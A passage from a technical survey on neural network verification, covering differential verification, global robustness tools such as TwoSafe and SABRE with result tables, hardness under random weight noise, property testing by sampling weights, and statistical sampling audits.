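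Differential verification does not help with plain Top-1 equivalence. Suppose it shows that compression changes the lead of class 1 over class 2 by at most 0.3. Top-1 equivalence also covers inputs where the original network's lead is 0, and for those the compressed network's lead could be −0.3, which would change the class. The bound can complete the proof only if it shows that the lead never falls. A bound of 0.3 is enough when the original lead is 2.2, or about 90% confidence with two classes, because the compressed network then still leads by at least 1.9. In the experiments, computing the differences only slowed the Top-1 checks down.

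### Results for global robustness

For equivalence, both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero. For global robustness, the two inputs can differ by up to ε, and the verifier has to represent all such pairs without adding too many others. Athavale and colleagues do this in their tool TwoSafe by giving the two inputs a large shared part and small separate parts. For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, they write

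x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c range from −1 to 1. Both inputs then stay between 0 and 1, and their difference, 0.05(b − c), is at most 0.1 in size. Every permitted pair has this form, which the authors proved with the proof assistant Isabelle.

Splitting the region also needs care. A verifier that split the domain at ½ and compared only inputs in the same half would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51. TwoSafe can instead split the range of a, which gives overlapping regions from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, so every permitted pair lies within at least one region.

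Athavale and colleagues tested four networks at confidence thresholds down to 60%, with a time limit of two hours per check. The table shows the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved robustness for ε = 0.001, under the original definition and under the symmetric one, which compares only pairs of confident answers.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU nodes | Original definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
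| Law school data | 4 | 7 | 60%, in 1.3 seconds | 60%, in 2 seconds |
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 90%, in 0.7 seconds | 80%, in 58 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 70%, in 112 minutes | 60%, in 115 minutes |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 60%, in 1.4 seconds | 60%, in 11 seconds |

The earlier tool proved robustness only for the law school network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples. One reason is that its softmax approximation can be off by up to 40 percentage points with five classes.

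The number of nodes poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The largest network took seconds, while the ACAS Xu network took almost two hours even though the check covered only part of its domain. The ACAS Xu network is deep, with six hidden layers of 50 nodes each. The activity network's training penalized large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

The proved distance is also very small compared with the activity network's input range of −1 to 1. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved that network robust only at 99% under the original definition and at 90% under the symmetric one. At 60%, it found a genuine counterexample to robustness under the symmetric definition.

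### Splitting on differences

Fukuda and colleagues study the version of global robustness that limits the change in a single output. Their tool SABRE starts from RaVeN, an existing tool that computes bounds on differences. If those bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem by whether a node's weighted sum is larger in the first run or the second, whereas most verifiers split by whether a single node is active.

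Suppose the sums in the two runs differ by d, which can range from −0.1 to 0.1. The ReLU outputs then differ by an amount between 0 and d. A linear approximation that covers both signs of d is less precise. For example, it allows the outputs to differ by 0.05 at d = 0, even though they must be equal there. If the verifier treats d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 as separate cases, linear inequalities can describe each one without this error.

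The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved, how many more SABRE solved, and how many more the better of two single-node splitting methods solved.

| Benchmark | Nodes | Problems | Time limit (minutes) | RaVeN | SABRE, further | Single-node splitting, further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
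| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE did worse than single-node splitting on CIFAR because it solved only 5 problems at the smallest input distance, 1/256, while single-node splitting solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and single-node splitting solved 4. Splitting on a difference helps less when that difference can vary only slightly.

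For the image networks, each check covers a small box around one image, with the limit on each pixel's change ranging from 2/256 to 12/256. Both inputs can vary within the box, so the property is relational, but a proof for one box doesn't cover images outside it. SABRE is also incomplete because it still approximates some ReLU nodes after fixing the sign of every difference, so a network may be robust even when SABRE gives no answer.

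### Random noise in the weights

The networks in hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, so verification might become easy if the weights were slightly noisy. Smoothed analysis studies this kind of question by letting an adversary choose a difficult instance, adding a little random noise to its numbers, and averaging the running time over the noise. It explains why the simplex method for linear programming works well in practice despite its bad worst-case running time.

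Random noise in a network's weights does not make exact verification easy. Soltanalian (2026) proves this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* for bounding a network's output, even with one hidden layer. In earlier constructions such as the violation gadget, the answer can depend on a single clause, and noise in thousands of weights can hide an effect that small. Soltanalian therefore uses a stronger hardness result, that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses.

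For a clause with literal values l₁, l₂ and l₃ and average L, the network computes

⅔·(max(0, l₁ − ½) + max(0, l₂ − ½) + max(0, l₃ − ½)) − max(0, L − ⅓).

On 0/1 inputs, this is ⅓ if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is violated. With two true literals, for example, it is ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total over all m clauses. The maximum output is therefore m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for a formula of the other kind. The gap between them grows with m.

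The noise in each weight and bias has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. For 64 clauses, it shifts the output by at most about 0.57 on average, but only a shift of at least 1.07 could change the answer. The answer changes with probability at most e^(−m/8), so a fast verifier for noisy networks could still distinguish the two kinds of formula.

The theorem concerns a single run, but the same construction works for global robustness. At the all-½ input, every clause contributes −1/6, its lowest possible value. Within a distance of ½ from that input, the output can therefore change by m/2 if the formula is satisfiable and by at most about 0.467m otherwise. Global robustness compares two outputs, and both contain noise, so the noise level must be halved for the argument to hold.

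Noise affects exact equivalence differently. If two networks receive independent noise, they almost certainly compute different functions, so the answer is almost always "no".

These results don't show that trained networks are hard to verify, because they concern networks that an adversary chooses before noise is added. A proof about a network with deliberately added noise doesn't automatically apply to the original network.

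### Reading a sample of the weights

Property testing saves time by reading only some of the weights and accepting a small chance of error. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* applies it to networks with 0/1 inputs, weights between −1 and 1, and no biases. A positive output counts as 1, and any other output counts as 0. In the simplest case, the property is that the result is 0 for every input.

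A network is (ε, δ)-far from always answering 0 if no change to a fraction ε of the weights in each layer would make it answer 0 on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. The tester must accept a network that always answers 0 and reject a network that is (ε, δ)-far from doing so, in each case with probability at least ⅔. It may accept or reject any other network.

For one hidden layer, the tester picks some inputs and hidden nodes at random and reads the weights that connect them. It then checks whether this small network, with a suitable bias added at the output, always answers 0. If λ is the permitted probability of error, the number of weights it reads is at most a constant times

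ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε⁶,

however large the network is. The constant can matter a great deal in practice. Even without it, the formula gives about 12 million weights for ε = 0.1 and λ = ⅓, and over 30 trillion for ε = 0.01. A network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden nodes has only about a million weights, so reading all of them would be cheaper.

A pass is evidence that the network is close to one that nearly always answers 0, but the network itself may still answer 1 on many inputs. Suppose one of 1,000 hidden nodes contains a backdoor, and the network would always answer 0 without it. Setting that node's outgoing weight to zero changes only 0.1% of the weights in the output layer, so a tester with ε = 0.01 may accept the network. Closeness in this sense is a weak condition, because the paper proves that every network in its basic model is close either to one that always answers 0 or to one that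 computes the logical "or" of its inputs.

A tester that never rejects a correct network must read a number of weights at least proportional to the number of hidden nodes, but every rejection comes with an input on which the network outputs 1. These guarantees use a δ that counts all 0/1 inputs equally. If δ instead refers to an unknown distribution, such as the inputs that occur in practice, the number of weights a tester must read grows almost in proportion to the number of input nodes.

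### Testing random inputs

A sampling audit runs the network on random inputs and counts failures. A similar audit can estimate approval rates for group fairness. If n independent samples produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 samples. The bound holds only for the distribution the samples came from, and only if the auditor did not choose the inputs after seeing earlier results.

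For equivalence, passing the audit puts an upper bound on how often the two networks disagree. For global robustness, the auditor has to sample pairs of inputs, for example by choosing an input and then a random neighbour within distance ε. Passing bounds how often random noise changes the answer, but not how many inputs an attacker could exploit, because an input with 561 coordinates can have a harmful neighbour that random sampling will almost never find.

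According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV and its successor n2v can now use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sampled outputs to construct a region that contains a new output with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction can handle larger networks than NNV's exact analysis, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

Reading weights can reveal problems that sampling inputs misses. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* constructs networks that are far from always answering 0, yet answer 1 so rarely that finding an input that produces a 1 takes exponentially many random samples on average. The paper's tester detects these networks by reading a fixed number of weights. Neither this tester nor random sampling is likely to detect a backdoor that sits in a single node and responds to a single rare input.
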